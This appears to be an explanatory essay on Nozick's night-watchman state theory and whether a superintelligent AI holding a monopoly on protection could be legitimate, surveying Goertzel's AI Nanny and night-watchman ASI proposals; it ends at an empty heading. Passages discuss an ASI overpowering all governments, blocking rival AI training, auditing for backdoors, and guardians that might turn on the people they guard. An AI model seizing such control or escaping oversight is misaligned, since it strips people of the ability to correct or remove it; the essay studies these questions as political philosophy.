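# Night-watchman state theory and the legitimacy of an AI that holds a monopoly on protection

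## States, legitimacy and the right to enforce: the background

A night-watchman state, or minimal state, only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. It has police, courts and an army, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick*, and leaves schooling, health care and poor relief to voluntary effort. Its best-known defence is *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a private protection firm could grow into such a state without violating anyone's rights, and that any state with wider tasks would violate people's rights.

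Nozick wrote about firms staffed by people. If someone built an AI system stronger than any government and gave it the single job of preventing violence, that system would be in roughly the position Nozick's firm ends up in. He asked what could give the firm the right to use force on people who never agreed to it, and the same question would apply to the AI system.

### What makes something a state

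Writers in the tradition of the German sociologist Max Weber define the state by its monopoly on force within a territory. Nozick, borrowing a point from the philosopher Marshall Cohen, argues that this definition fails if taken literally, because states continue to exist alongside groups like the Mafia and the Ku Klux Klan that use force without the state's permission. Claiming the monopoly can't be what defines a state either, since anyone can claim it. For a state to exist, Nozick concludes, some person or organization must alone decide who may use force in the territory, announcing that, as far as cost and feasibility allow, it will punish everyone it finds to have used force without its permission.

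His second condition is that a state owes protection to everyone living within its borders, including those who pay nothing, so some residents normally pay for the safety of others. A security company, by contrast, guards only its customers.

Nozick treats these as two necessary conditions and says that a complete definition would be messy. Later in the book he loosens the first, counting a firm as a state if it is the only body in the territory whose decisions about force prevail, even if it never claims an exclusive right to make them. He sometimes calls such a firm "a statelike entity" as a reminder of this concession. An AI could come to hold this looser kind of monopoly without anyone proclaiming it.

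Anarchists object to these two features of the state. The monopoly stops people from enforcing their own rights, and universal protection makes some people pay for the protection of others. Nozick took the objection seriously, partly because of a long conversation with the economist Murray Rothbard, who held that every state, even a minimal one, violates rights.

The name "night-watchman" came from an opponent of the idea, the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle. In *The Working Man's Programme*, a lecture he gave on 12 April 1862, he ascribed to the bourgeoisie the view that the state exists only to protect each individual's freedom and property. He called this a night watchman's idea, because a watchman's whole job is to prevent robbery and burglary. (The 1884 English translation has "policeman", but Lassalle's word was *Nachtwächter*.) He added that, on this view, a country without thieves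 would need no state, which he thought absurd.

Lassalle mocked the night-watchman state because he thought it would let the stronger and richer exploit the rest. If people were all equally strong, clever, educated and rich, he said, it might be enough for the state to guarantee each person the free use of his own powers, but they are not. He wanted the state to help people reach a level of education and freedom that none of them could reach alone. Libertarians, including Nozick, have since adopted his phrase as a plain description of the state they want.

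### Rights that hold without a state

Nozick's book begins with the claim that individuals have rights, and that there are things no person or group may do to them. He means natural rights, which people have before any government or contract exists, so governments can be judged by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes these rights as negative, meaning that they rule out certain ways of treating a person but do not require anyone to provide her with anything. For example, you have no duty to refrain from scratching your nose, and everyone else has an enforceable duty not to stop you.

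Nozick calls such rights "side constraints", which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. He imagines a mob, enraged by a crime, that is burning and killing its way through part of a town and might be calmed if an innocent man were punished for it. Someone who aims to minimize total rights violations has reason to punish him, but someone who treats rights as side constraints must not. Nozick defends side constraints by arguing that people are separate. No larger social being exists that loses a little and gains more, so the man would lose the only life he has for other people's benefit. An instruction to a machine to "protect people's rights" fits either position, and the two conflict in the emergencies where a protector would have most to do.

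Nozick admits to leaving two gaps in his theory. He gives no precise account of where natural rights come from, and he does not say whether side constraints are absolute or may give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", a question he hopes largely to avoid. The second gap is tolerable for a state that mostly deals with ordinary crime, but it matters much more for an AI protector whose makers want it mainly to prevent catastrophes.

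Nozick takes these rights, and the setting in which he studies them, from the English philosopher John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1690). In Locke's state of nature, people have moral rights but there is no state. They are free and equal, and nobody has authority over anybody else. They are still under a moral law, which reason can discover: "no one ought to harm another in his life, health, liberty, or possessions". Locke thought the state of nature also existed in his own time, among people with no common judge on earth to appeal to, and among the rulers of independent countries in their dealings with one another.

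Locke held that in the state of nature, where there is no government, everyone has the right to enforce the moral law. He reasoned that a law nobody may enforce would be in vain, so somebody must have the right to enforce it. Since no one in the state of nature has more authority than anyone else, if one person has that right, everyone does. Locke expected readers to find this strange, and in reply he pointed out that governments punish foreigners for crimes committed on their soil, though the foreigners never came under the authority of the country's lawmakers. He could see no explanation except that governments punish with a power that every person originally had.

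The right to enforce is each person's right in the state of nature to defend rights, exact restitution and punish violators. Anyone may punish a violator, but only the injured person has a right to restitution (Locke calls it reparation), though others may help him collect it. This is why, in Locke's view, a magistrate can pardon a thief but cannot cancel what the thief owes the victim. Locke also limited the whole right to what is proportionate to the offence, meaning as much as serves for reparation and restraint.

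Nozick finds the open right to punish plausible but hard to put into practice. He suggests reading it weakly, as a liberty to punish that others may share, so that no one has a right to be the one who punishes. This still leaves open whether sadists would race to punish first, whether an offender could arrange for a friend to punish him lightly, and whether a stranger could override a victim who wants mercy. Nozick concludes that there seems to be no neat way to understand how the right would work.

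The practical troubles are worse. People who judge their own cases overestimate the harm done to them and punish too much, and the other side sees the excessive punishment as a new injury. This leads to feuds, and Nozick points out that nothing firmly ends them, because even if one family swears it has finished, the other can't be sure the first won't change its mind when a good opportunity comes. A weak person may also be unable to enforce their rights against a strong one.

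Locke granted that government is the proper remedy for the problems of the state of nature, where people judge their own cases, but he warned that absolute monarchs "are but men". An absolute monarch also judges his own case, and nobody may question him, so putting a multitude under his rule does not solve the problem. Locke thought the state of nature was better than that, because there a person who judges wrongly is at least answerable to the rest of mankind.

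### Justification, legitimacy and the duty to obey

If everyone agrees that life under a state is better than life without it, the state is justified, in the sense that there is good reason to have it. That alone does not make the state legitimate over a particular person, which would mean having the right to coerce her. Similarly, a neighbour who would manage your money far better than you do may not take over your bank account, even if you have every reason to let him.

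As A. John Simmons complains in *Justification and Legitimacy*, philosophers usually treat justifying a state and showing that it is legitimate as requiring the same arguments. His own view that only consent makes a state legitimate depends on distinguishing the two.

A further question is whether the person has a duty to obey the law, so that she does wrong by breaking it even when nobody would ever find out. Song, in *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, describes legitimate states as having the right to rule and to enforce their laws by coercion, and says that on the traditional view citizens have a corresponding obligation to obey. *The Idea of a Legitimate State* reports that the traditional account explains legitimacy in terms of that obligation. Other philosophers hold that a state can be legitimate even if its citizens have no duty to obey. A goalkeeper is entitled to stop a shot even though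 the striker has no duty to miss, and perhaps a state may likewise be entitled to stop people from breaking the law even when they do no wrong by trying.

Nozick observes that in political theory, "legitimate" implies that the holder of power is specially entitled to it. He compares a dominant protection firm to a restaurant. Customers who choose to eat there authorize it to serve and bill them, but it was never entitled to be the one they chose. Similarly, a firm could be entitled to use a certain power without being entitled to be the one that has it. On his account, a minimal state also has no rights that each individual lacks. This is a weaker kind of legitimacy than most governments claim, and a reader who wants the stronger kind may accept every step of Nozick's argument and still find it incomplete.

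### A protector nobody can challenge

A guardian AI would be an AI system with overwhelming power whose task is limited to stopping force and other specified grave harms. This definition leaves open who builds the system and which harms are specified. The most likely candidate is an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, because a less capable system probably could not overpower every government. A guardian AI's task could be narrower than that of a minimal state, which also enforces contracts and protects people from fraud.

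Existing states depend on the people they govern. Nozick notes that an openly plundering protection firm would have a harder time than a state does, because people who think a state legitimate pay its taxes and fight its battles voluntarily, and a plunderer's victims would not. Rival firms might also unite against it, though he is less confident that a boycott would work. A guardian AI would by definition be too strong for any alliance of rivals. It might also need neither soldiers nor taxpayers, in which case people who judged it illegitimate could not weaken it by withdrawing their help.

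Locke's warning about monarchs applies only in part to a guardian AI. He objected that monarchs "are but men", and so share the partiality that makes people bad judges in their own cases. Someone who favours a guardian AI could argue that it escapes this partiality because it has no relatives to favour and no pride to avenge. Whether an actual system would be impartial is an open question. Even if it were, Locke's other objection would remain, because a protector that nobody can question is not answerable for its mistakes.

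A small example makes the positions easier to compare. An island has 1,000 residents and no government. One protective agency, a firm that protects and enforces its clients' rights, has signed up 950 of them. The other 50, called independents, look after their own rights. One independent finds her boat gone and believes that a client took it. On Locke's account, she may recover the boat or its value and punish the thief in proportion to the theft. But she would be judging her own case, and the client may be innocent. The agency's guards are strong enough to stop her if they decide to.

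Nozick sets no minimum size for a state, though he rules out a person alone on a quarter acre and three people on an island one block square. He also requires that almost everyone be a client and that the independents be the weaker side. He gives no percentage, but 95 percent seems enough. Under his loosened first condition for statehood, the agency has its monopoly once it is the only body able to enforce its judgments about the use of force. It meets the second condition only when it also protects the 50 independents, and Nozick argued that it would owe them this protection as compensation for forbidding them to act for themselves.

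The woman with the missing boat may agree that the island is better off with the agency and still deny that its guards have any right to hold her back. Even if they do have that right, she can ask whether it would be wrong to slip past them at night to fetch the boat.

Suppose the agency's owners hand the running of it to an AI that no one on or off the island can overpower. The contracts stay the same, and the same 50 people remain outside them. But while people ran the agency, its guards could refuse an order and its clients could take their money to a new firm. Under the AI, refusing or leaving would make a difference only if the AI allowed it. The 950 clients signed up with a firm they could leave, so it is not obvious that their consent extends to the AI-run agency. If it doesn't, they can ask the same question as the woman with the boat.

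## Nozick's argument from protective agencies to the minimal state

Nozick would answer the woman with the missing boat by explaining how the agency came to be on the island. He thinks that if nobody did anything impermissible at any stage of its rise, the agency may hold her back even though she never agreed to it.

Nozick starts from the best anarchy one could reasonably hope for, a state of nature in which people mostly respect one another's rights. Comparing the state with the most brutal anarchy imaginable would make it easy to defend, but the fair comparison would then be with the most brutal state imaginable, and he thinks the anarchy would be preferable. He says a state would be justified if it would be better than the best anarchy, if it would be an improvement once it arose, or if it would arise by a process with no morally impermissible steps. He argues mostly for the last of these.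 Showing that anarchy decays into a state, as a healthy body ages, would only give people reason to resign themselves to the state.

Nozick introduces the monopoly on force and the protection of everyone, the two features that anarchists object to, in separate steps. A dominant agency becomes an ultraminimal state when it forbids unapproved enforcement against its clients but still protects only those who pay. It becomes a minimal state when it protects the others too. He argues that the monopoly will arise by itself, without violating anyone's rights, but that the agency's owners are morally required to protect everyone. He expects them to do so because he assumes that people generally act as they ought. If they refused, they would have no right to maintain their monopoly.

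### From neighbours to a dominant agency

Suppose the island has no agency yet. When someone steals a fishing net, the owner may take it back, and his neighbours may help him out of friendship, for pay, or because they will want his help later. Some islanders agree that all of them will answer any member's call for help. Nozick calls such groups mutual-protection associations. They violate nobody's rights, because the members do together only what each was already entitled to do alone.

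The groups work badly, though, because everyone is always on call and a quarrelsome member can summon the rest just by claiming to have been wronged. When two members quarrel, each calls on the same neighbours. A group could refuse to take sides, but then factions would form inside it, and an aggressor would have a reason to join every group on the island, since no group would act against its own member. Nozick therefore expects the groups that last to adopt some procedure to find out who is in the right. They would also want one for quarrels with outsiders, if only to avoid fighting over every member's grievance.

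People usually pay someone else to do a tiresome duty, so some islanders take jobs as guards and a few start firms that sell protection at various prices. A client could buy less than the full service, for example by asking a respected neighbour to judge his dispute and then collecting the damages himself. Nozick nevertheless expects the same firm to end up handling detection, judgment and punishment. Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, finds it more plausible that specialized services would appear and sellers would bundle them, as they already do in private security and insurance.

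Clients can keep their right to enforce, but if one takes revenge without his firm's permission, the firm won't protect him from retaliation. Nozick thinks this would make private enforcement among clients of the same firm very rare.

Now suppose there are two firms, one at the harbour and one on the hill. A harbour client accuses a hill client of theft, both firms investigate, and they reach opposite verdicts. Nozick sees three ways this can end:

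1. The firms fight and the same one always wins, so the loser's clients go over to the winner.
2. Each firm wins near its own base. People who live near the wrong one move house or switch firms, and the island ends up with a border across it.
3. The firms are evenly matched, or they see in advance that fighting would be endless and costly. They agree to accept the decisions of some third judge, or they make rules about which firm handles which cases.

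In each case almost everyone in an area ends up under one system for settling disputes and enforcing rights.

Nozick expects a near-monopoly in protection even though no government grants one, for two reasons. First, the value of protection depends on how strong other people's protectors are. The second-best firm can't help its clients much when they quarrel with clients of the best one, and it becomes less useful as more people join its rival, so more of its clients leave. Second, the firms come into violent conflict with each other. Most markets don't end this way. The island's second-best baker, for example, can stay in business because his bread is just as filling whatever his rival bakes, and the two can avoid violence.

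Nozick's critics dispute that an alliance of firms is a monopoly. The anarchist writer Roy Childs, whom Warren cites with approval, said one might as well claim that the world's farmers have a monopoly on food. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the allied firms share a court that decides whose verdict counts, and farmers have no such court deciding which of them may farm. Still, a client who dislikes one allied firm can move to another, so the alliance has a weaker hold on him than a single firm would.

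Nozick assumes that each firm tries in good faith to stay within Locke's moral law. Clients switch firms voluntarily, and the firm they leave had no right to their business. Battles between firms are harder to excuse, because when two firms fight over whether a man is a thief, one of them has the facts wrong and its guards, however honest, are using force without a good reason. The process is easiest to defend when the firms agree on a judge before anyone gets hurt. Warren, who rejects the argument as a whole, accepts that one firm's rise to dominance doesn't inherently violate anyone's rights.

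### Why nobody has to plan the state

The islanders wanted safety and the firms wanted customers. None of them set out to found a state, yet the result looks designed. Nozick calls accounts of this kind invisible-hand explanations, after Adam Smith's phrase for how people pursuing their own gain can promote an end they never intended. One of Nozick's examples is the origin of money. Locke thought that people had to agree to invent money and to form a civil society, and Nozick thinks he was wrong about both. Under barter it is hard to find someone who has what you want and wants what you have, so people accept goods that they know many others want. This makes those goods even easier to trade, and eventually people use them as money.

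Another example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose people want to live where 55 percent of the residents belong to their own group, and they move house until they do. Schelling showed that these moves can add up to extreme segregation, even though nobody wanted it. An invisible hand can produce bad results, so the fact that a state arose this way is not in itself a reason to favor it. A writer in Mises Wire, an online magazine of the libertarian Mises Institute, points out that Nozick claims not only that no step violates anyone's rights but also that each step is reasonable to take. Someone who used high-pressure selling to talk a whole street into giving him its property might violate no rights, but that would do little to justify the outcome.

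Nozick leaves out the planners to avoid a circular explanation. If people founded the state because they wanted one, the explanation would already include the state, as the object of their wishes. He hopes to explain politics entirely from things that are not political. He doesn't claim that any real state arose as the island's agency did. He calls his story a potential explanation, one that would be correct if everything in it were true, and he thinks people can learn a lot from such a story even if it is false. Lind's *The Failure of Nozick's Invisible-Hand Justification of the Political State* separates two purposes that the state of nature serves for Nozick, to justify the state and to explain it.

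Whether anybody planned the outcome should not matter for justifying it. Nozick's test is whether any step was impermissible, and people can take a permissible step on purpose. Somebody would presumably have to plan a guardian AI, but the planning alone would not make it illegitimate by his test. Its builders would still have to show that they violated nobody's rights on the way, which may be hard if the system gained its power suddenly.

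### Stopping the independents

By now 950 islanders are clients and 50 are independents, including the woman with the boat. Nozick suggests that a situation like this might have arisen in North America if settlers had not forced Native Americans off their land and some Native Americans had refused to join the settlers' society. He notes that, according to Locke, no one may force such people into civil society.

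The agency could try to keep independents at a distance by having its clients admit to their land only people who promise not to retaliate there, which would leave holes in the agency's territory. But this wouldn't stop an independent who could strike from across the boundary or arrive by helicopter. The agency could instead let independents enforce their rights as they see them, check afterwards, and punish only those who made a mistake or went too far. That would fully respect the woman's right to enforce. But if she is wrong about who took her boat, the client may be badly hurt or dead before the agency checks.

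Nozick thinks the agency may step in beforehand, and his reasons depend on when people may forbid an action and when they may only demand payment for it. He pictures a line around each person that marks the area their rights protect. One possible rule would let anyone cross the line without asking, so long as he fully compensated the victim, leaving her no worse off than if he had stayed out.

He objects that this rule divides gains unfairly. Suppose you would pay up to $100 to use a neighbour's boat for a day and she would accept as little as $20. If you had to ask her, you would agree on a price in between. If you could take the boat and pay later, she would get $20 and you would keep the whole benefit of the exchange.

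The rule would also frighten people. If someone told you he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month jumping at noises. Other people living under the rule would be afraid too, and those who were never injured would not be compensated for their fear. By contrast, Nozick says he would not spend a month in fear if he knew someone might take his car and fully compensate him for the loss and inconvenience. He concludes that people may forbid assault outright, but may allow some less frightening boundary crossings with payment afterwards, where asking first is impossible or very costly.

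It is harder to decide which risky activities to prohibit. A railway exposes passers-by to some chance of harm, but banning everything that does so would be far too strict. An independent who punishes someone also imposes a risk, since she may have the wrong person or punish too harshly. Nozick thinks this risk can be high enough, even when a mistake is far from certain, to justify stopping her until the agency has found out whether its client wronged her.

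Here Nozick relies on the clients' procedural rights, which are rights to have a reliable and fair method decide one's guilt before one is punished. A client may resist anyone who tries to punish him without such a method, and he may appoint the agency to resist on his behalf. The agency then uses only rights that its clients already had. It announces that it will punish anyone who punishes a client without first using an acceptable procedure, even if the client turns out to be guilty. So even if the independent is right that this client took her boat, insisting on it doesn't help her, because she has not yet established it in a way that he has to accept.

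In a passage that Warren quotes, Nozick says that the agency will ban procedures it has too little information about, as well as bad ones. Warren points out that Nozick has to let the agency act on its own beliefs about risk. If only the actual riskiness of a procedure counted, the islanders would have to settle which procedures were risky before the story could continue. Letting the agency act on its beliefs avoids this, but it also means that the agency judges the methods of everyone who might challenge it.

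### Why the agency must protect people who don't pay

The ban makes the agency an ultraminimal state and puts the independents at a disadvantage. The woman may no longer go after a client by herself, and the agency doesn't protect her. A dishonest client could rob her again, knowing that the guards would stop her if she came for him.

Nozick's remedy is the principle of compensation, which requires those who forbid others a risky activity to compensate the people disadvantaged by the ban. As Warren stresses, Nozick admits that he is not completely comfortable relying on a principle whose details he hasn't worked out, though he thinks the missing details don't affect his argument. The independents have lost the power to protect themselves against the agency's clients, so the agency compensates them by protecting them against those clients, sometimes for less than its usual price. In doing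 so it becomes a minimal state.

The clients' fees may now pay for other people's protection, which looks like the redistribution that libertarians object to. Nozick replies that whether an arrangement is redistributive depends on the reasons for it. A court that makes a thief return stolen money isn't redistributing wealth, and neither is an agency that pays compensation it owes. On this reasoning, the agency would not have to pay for the independents' schooling, because it never stopped them from getting any.

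Nozick argues that someone who cares deeply about rights can consistently defend an ultraminimal state, which leaves some people's rights unprotected. A person who treats rights as side constraints must not violate them, but he doesn't have to protect everyone else's. The agency owes the independents protection because it has disarmed them. If it had never forbidden them anything, it could have left them to look after themselves. By the same reasoning, whoever ran a guardian AI that could stop anyone from using force would owe compensation to the people it disarmed without their agreement, if this left them worse off. There could be a great many of them.

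An independent may turn down the agency's offer of compensation. Nozick allows this in passing, and Warren takes him to mean that the agency does not violate her rights even if she refuses. The agency could then meet its obligation by offering something she thinks inadequate, which Warren finds hard to accept. He also doubts that the arrangement would last, because cheap protection for independents gives clients a reason to quit, and the agency might have to raise its prices for those who stay.

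One reason to doubt this worry is that the agency protects an independent only against its clients. On the island, she would have to protect herself against the other 49 independents, while a client would be protected against everyone. But the client's advantage shrinks as more islanders sign up, and it is small once few independents remain. If the discount for independents were large, Warren would probably be right.

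### A monopoly in fact

The agency now decides, for almost everyone on the island, which uses of force will stand. Nozick doesn't say it has any special right to do so. Everyone may resist an unreliable procedure, the independents as well as the agency's clients. But the agency judges its own court to be reliable and fair, and believes that people generally know this, so it will punish anyone who resists. Nobody else can act on their own judgment in this way with impunity. In the passage that Warren quotes, Nozick says that the agency occupies "a unique position by virtue of its power" although it claims no monopoly. He calls this a de facto monopoly.

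This is his answer to an anarchist who asks what right some people have to punish while forbidding others to do so. If the agency claimed a special right, Nozick would have to explain where it came from, since nobody in the state of nature has authority over anyone else. He can reply that the agency has only the right that everyone has, plus the strength to act on it. A critic might complain, accurately, that strength then decides whose judgment prevails. Nozick's defence is that the strong may use force only to apply a principle that anyone could rightly apply, and that they must compensate the people they hold back.

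Ralf Bader, in *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state*, argues that this notion allows for states that are justified in claiming a monopoly on coercion even though they have no authority and their citizens have no political obligation. On this view, the woman on the island would do nothing wrong merely by disobeying the guards and slipping past them at night, though taking a boat that wasn't hers would be wrong. The guards would also do nothing wrong by stopping her.

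The agency's monopoly does not cover disputes among the independents, because neither party is threatening a client and the agency therefore has no client's procedural rights to enforce. According to Warren, Nozick thinks that the agency is still a state, because a state could also stay out of disputes in which everyone involved had chosen to do without it. Warren grants this for the sake of argument, but he notes that a state's monopoly might require it to intervene in at least some violent disputes among nonclients. A guardian AI that stopped all killing, including killing among people who had no dealings with its owners or clients, would do more than Nozick's two principles require. Its defenders would need a further reason, for example that the weapons involved could also harm its clients.

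### What the argument would prove

Nozick says surprisingly little about what would follow if every step of his argument worked. Warren distinguishes a weak reading of the argument from a strong one.

It is easy to show that some state could be justified. If all 1,000 islanders gave clear-headed, informed consent to the agency, even most anarchists would accept it, and a long account of protection firms would be unnecessary. But the anarchists Nozick was answering held that a state is justified only if everyone in its territory whose rights it would otherwise violate consents. On Warren's weak reading, Nozick tries to refute them by describing a possible minimal state that is justified even though some people never agreed to it. This would be an achievement, but it would not justify any existing state, because none arose as the island's agency did.

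In an essay in Mises Daily, the Mises Institute's online series, Rothbard wrote that Nozick's model could at best justify a state that really did develop through the invisible-hand process Nozick describes. Since no such state exists, he argued, no existing state can be justified, even if it later becomes minimal. According to Warren, he also quipped that Nozick ought to be arguing for anarchy, since it is apparently a necessary stage on the way to a justified state.

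On the strong reading, Nozick claims that a minimal state would have arisen if people had respected one another's rights, and that a minimal state is therefore justified in the actual world. This inference needs a principle that Warren calls counterfactual justification, on which a state is justified now if people who began in the state of nature and took only permissible steps would have ended up with it. Nozick never states the principle, but it fits his remark that a state would be justified if it "would arise" by permissible steps.

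Warren credits Bader with first setting out this logic clearly. Bader's *Counterfactual justifications of the state* presents it as distinct from the traditional hypothetical, teleological and historical kinds of justification. In Warren's summary, Bader asks which institutions would have arisen in the possible world most like ours in which nobody violated any rights, and holds that those institutions are justified in our world too. Similarly, a thief has to return a stolen car because the owner would still have it without the theft. On Bader's interpretation, Nozick uses an invisible hand and stops at a minimal state to keep the imagined world as close as possible to the real one.

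This reading would meet Rothbard's objection, but it requires a much stronger argument. Nozick would have to show that the islanders would form full-service agencies and that one agency, or one alliance of them, would come to dominate. Warren thinks he can't, because the firms might have remained specialized, or several might have coexisted in a stable market. It is also hard to be confident about which institutions a world without rights violations would have. Conquest and slavery have shaped who lives where and who owns what, so that world would be very different from this one.

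Warren thinks the argument fails even on the weak reading because of how the agency treats independents. He notes that many strict defenders of natural rights accept some exceptions to those rights, such as letting a doctor treat an unconscious passenger who can't consent, or letting someone fleeing an axe murderer cut across a stranger's land. Many would also allow an exception to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Nozick adds that the agency may forcibly stop someone whose procedure is risky, or merely unfamiliar, as long as it compensates her. Warren sees no principled way to contain this exception and thinks a state far larger than the minimal one could use it to justify itself. He would rather allow force only against aggressive acts, so that one may stop an armed robber trying to enter one's home but not a group of known robbers meeting for pizza.

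His objection is strong against the ban on unfamiliar procedures, since the agency might be stopping someone whose methods are better than its own. It is weaker against the ban on bad procedures, because an independent who has convicted a client on the basis of a dream, and is on her way to punish him, is more like the robber at the door than the robbers at the restaurant. Nozick could perhaps keep only the ban on bad procedures. But then independents with unfamiliar but sound methods could go on punishing clients, and the agency would lose its de facto monopoly.

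Nozick never replied to the many critics of his book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1989 he called his earlier libertarian position "seriously inadequate", and in 2001 he said he was still a libertarian, though a less hardcore one. Warren traces the change to the exceptions for risk and compensation, which he thinks Nozick realized he could not limit. This is a conjecture, and Nozick's own explanation in 1989 was that his theory had neglected the symbolic importance of a society's official concern with its problems.

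On the weak reading, a guardian AI's legitimacy would depend on its own history, on whether the people who built it and gave it power took only permissible steps and compensated those it stopped. On the strong reading, a bad history might not make it illegitimate, because a guardian AI could be justified if one would also have arisen in a world without rights violations. People who had seized power with such a system could then claim that something like it would have arisen anyway, and nobody would have a good way to check.

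## Proposals for a night-watchman AI and the reasons given for them

Nozick asked whether a protector could gain its power without wronging anyone, but people who propose a guardian AI usually do so because they expect new technology to give small groups, or one reckless government, the means to do irreparable harm. They want something strong enough to prevent it. Their proposals are mostly short essays and forum posts that outline the idea without working out a design.

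### A nanny for two hundred years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an early version in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He expected a Singularity, runaway growth of machine intelligence beyond the human level, and thought nobody yet knew how to make it turn out well. He imagined a mildly superhuman AI that would keep order while people worked on the problem. It would control worldwide surveillance systems and a large force of robots, and would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admitted was arbitrary.

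His argument has five premises:

1. Halting the advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, people need less intelligence and fewer resources to do great damage.
3. People also become less able to monitor technology and step in before a disaster.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable.

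Goertzel compares the nanny to government. He argues that Stone Age people could do without government because there were few of them and they had few dangerous technologies. He calls government and the nanny odious, but thinks human nature makes both necessary. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a nanny that would hold off the Singularity forever, which conflicts with the essay's fifth premise.

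The fourth premise is the most doubtful. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a superintelligence friendly. Goertzel thinks the hardest of these is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rapidly improves itself, and his nanny would be strongly inhibited from improving itself this way. But its makers would still have to state its goals correctly, which he concedes is a tough problem without a perfect solution. He replies "Oops" to the worry that someone might notice a fatal flaw after the nanny had been switched on.

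### A night watchman for the great powers

The forum post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, named after Nozick's state, proposes a narrower guardian AI. An AI alignment researcher, who works on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, wrote it after a week's visit to Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to superintelligence. Forethought did not endorse the post. The researcher later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022.

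The researcher assumes that the United States and China are racing to build ASI, that the last stretch takes a year or two, and that people have basically worked out how to align AI. Goertzel, by contrast, has to argue that his AI nanny could be made safe enough. One reader of the post replied that anyone who had solved alignment might do better to build an ASI that maximizes human flourishing. The researcher prefers a smaller task because rival governments want peace and could agree on it, but are much less likely to agree on what flourishing is.

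The night watchman would stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. States would still handle ordinary crime, including one-off murders.

The night watchman would also prevent anyone from building an ASI of comparable power that was not aligned to it, either by blocking the training or by auditing the new system. Governments may resent this limit, so the night watchman would keep improving itself in order to safely allow others more capable systems. It might pay for the improvements by earning money in the world economy.

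Some of its other duties go well beyond keeping the peace. It would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, because today's governments don't represent future people and can't know what they would be giving away. It would resist permanent dictatorships that used AI to stay in power. It would also forbid underhanded negotiating, such as the United States threatening to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal. A reader objected that most negotiation uses leverage, and that provisions like these would make governments reject the whole proposal. The objection seems right, and the core proposal would lose little without these provisions.

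The major powers would first negotiate a written specification of the night watchman's duties. They would then inspect the AI's training closely enough to be confident that it followed the specification and contained no backdoor. Later they could amend its duties or retire it by consensus. The specification would avoid naming the United States or China, since naming them might give them a privileged place long after they had stopped mattering.

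If the United States and China could not trust a single system, each might build its own. The Chinese system would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one would oversee everyone else. The researcher admits that this leaves open what happens when the systems disagree, for example if the American system tries to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system blocks it. Like Nozick's evenly matched firms, the two night watchmen could fight or accept a common judge. Other variants assign different threats to different systems, or have one system decide, another check that the decision is within bounds, and a third carry it out. The weakest version would rely on diplomacy and have no power to shoot down missiles.

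### A nightwatchman on every probe

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a world in which the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence until 2040. The nonprofit offers this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios's *First look* at the plan reports that its core is a verified slowdown agreed between the major powers. A supplement on space governance briefly suggests that every probe sent to colonize another star system might have to carry a "nightwatchman ASI" to stop the colonists from seizing resources that belong to others.

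Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (26 August 2026) develops this suggestion. On Earth a government can usually punish a crime after the fact. If one civilization conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and by then they might rather strengthen their own defences than punish the conqueror. Empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took from England to Australia. Enforcement across space would therefore have to be local and prevent harms that nobody could punish or repair.

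Forethought names three such harms. Colonists might waste resources in a race to claim as many stars as possible, or create suffering on an astronomical scale. Someone might also find a way to destroy the universe, for instance by triggering false vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all particles in its path. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, thinks there is about a 25 percent chance that this would be possible even with the most advanced technology.

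Each colony's guardian would be stronger than anything else there. It would inspect industry and computing closely enough to stop these harms, and it would let no fast probe leave without a copy of itself on board. The colonists would govern themselves in all other matters. They could also ask the guardian to enforce a contract with people in another galaxy, who might otherwise cheat for two million years before the news arrived. Forethought adds that the guardian might also collect taxes for public goods.

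Forethought wants the guardians to enforce the rules with "100% reliability", which it defines as an expected number of failures far below one across all civilizations and the whole future. It describes billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems, or at least 10<sup>15</sup> systems in total. If the guardian in each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever failing, about a thousand would fail. To meet the standard, each guardian's chance of failing would have to be well below one in 10<sup>15</sup>.

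Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software (software mathematically proven to meet its specification) may make such reliability possible. But the proof can't show that the specification is right. If the written definition of astronomical suffering leaves something out, a guardian could follow it perfectly and still permit the suffering.

Using one design everywhere would also expose every colony to the same flaw. Suppose each design has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal flaw. The chance that at least one guardian is flawed is 0.1 percent if they all share a design, but about 63 percent if the colonies use a thousand different designs. One flawed guardian may be enough to let vacuum decay happen, so a single design looks safer against that danger. Variety is better protection against guardians that turn on the people they guard, because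 only some of them would. Forethought acknowledges this tradeoff but doesn't resolve it.

Forethought would not trust any present government with this much surveillance, because the same tools can find political dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely limited tasks. Without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code, Forethought says, "we would probably oppose it."

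### Preventing catastrophe while leaving later choices open

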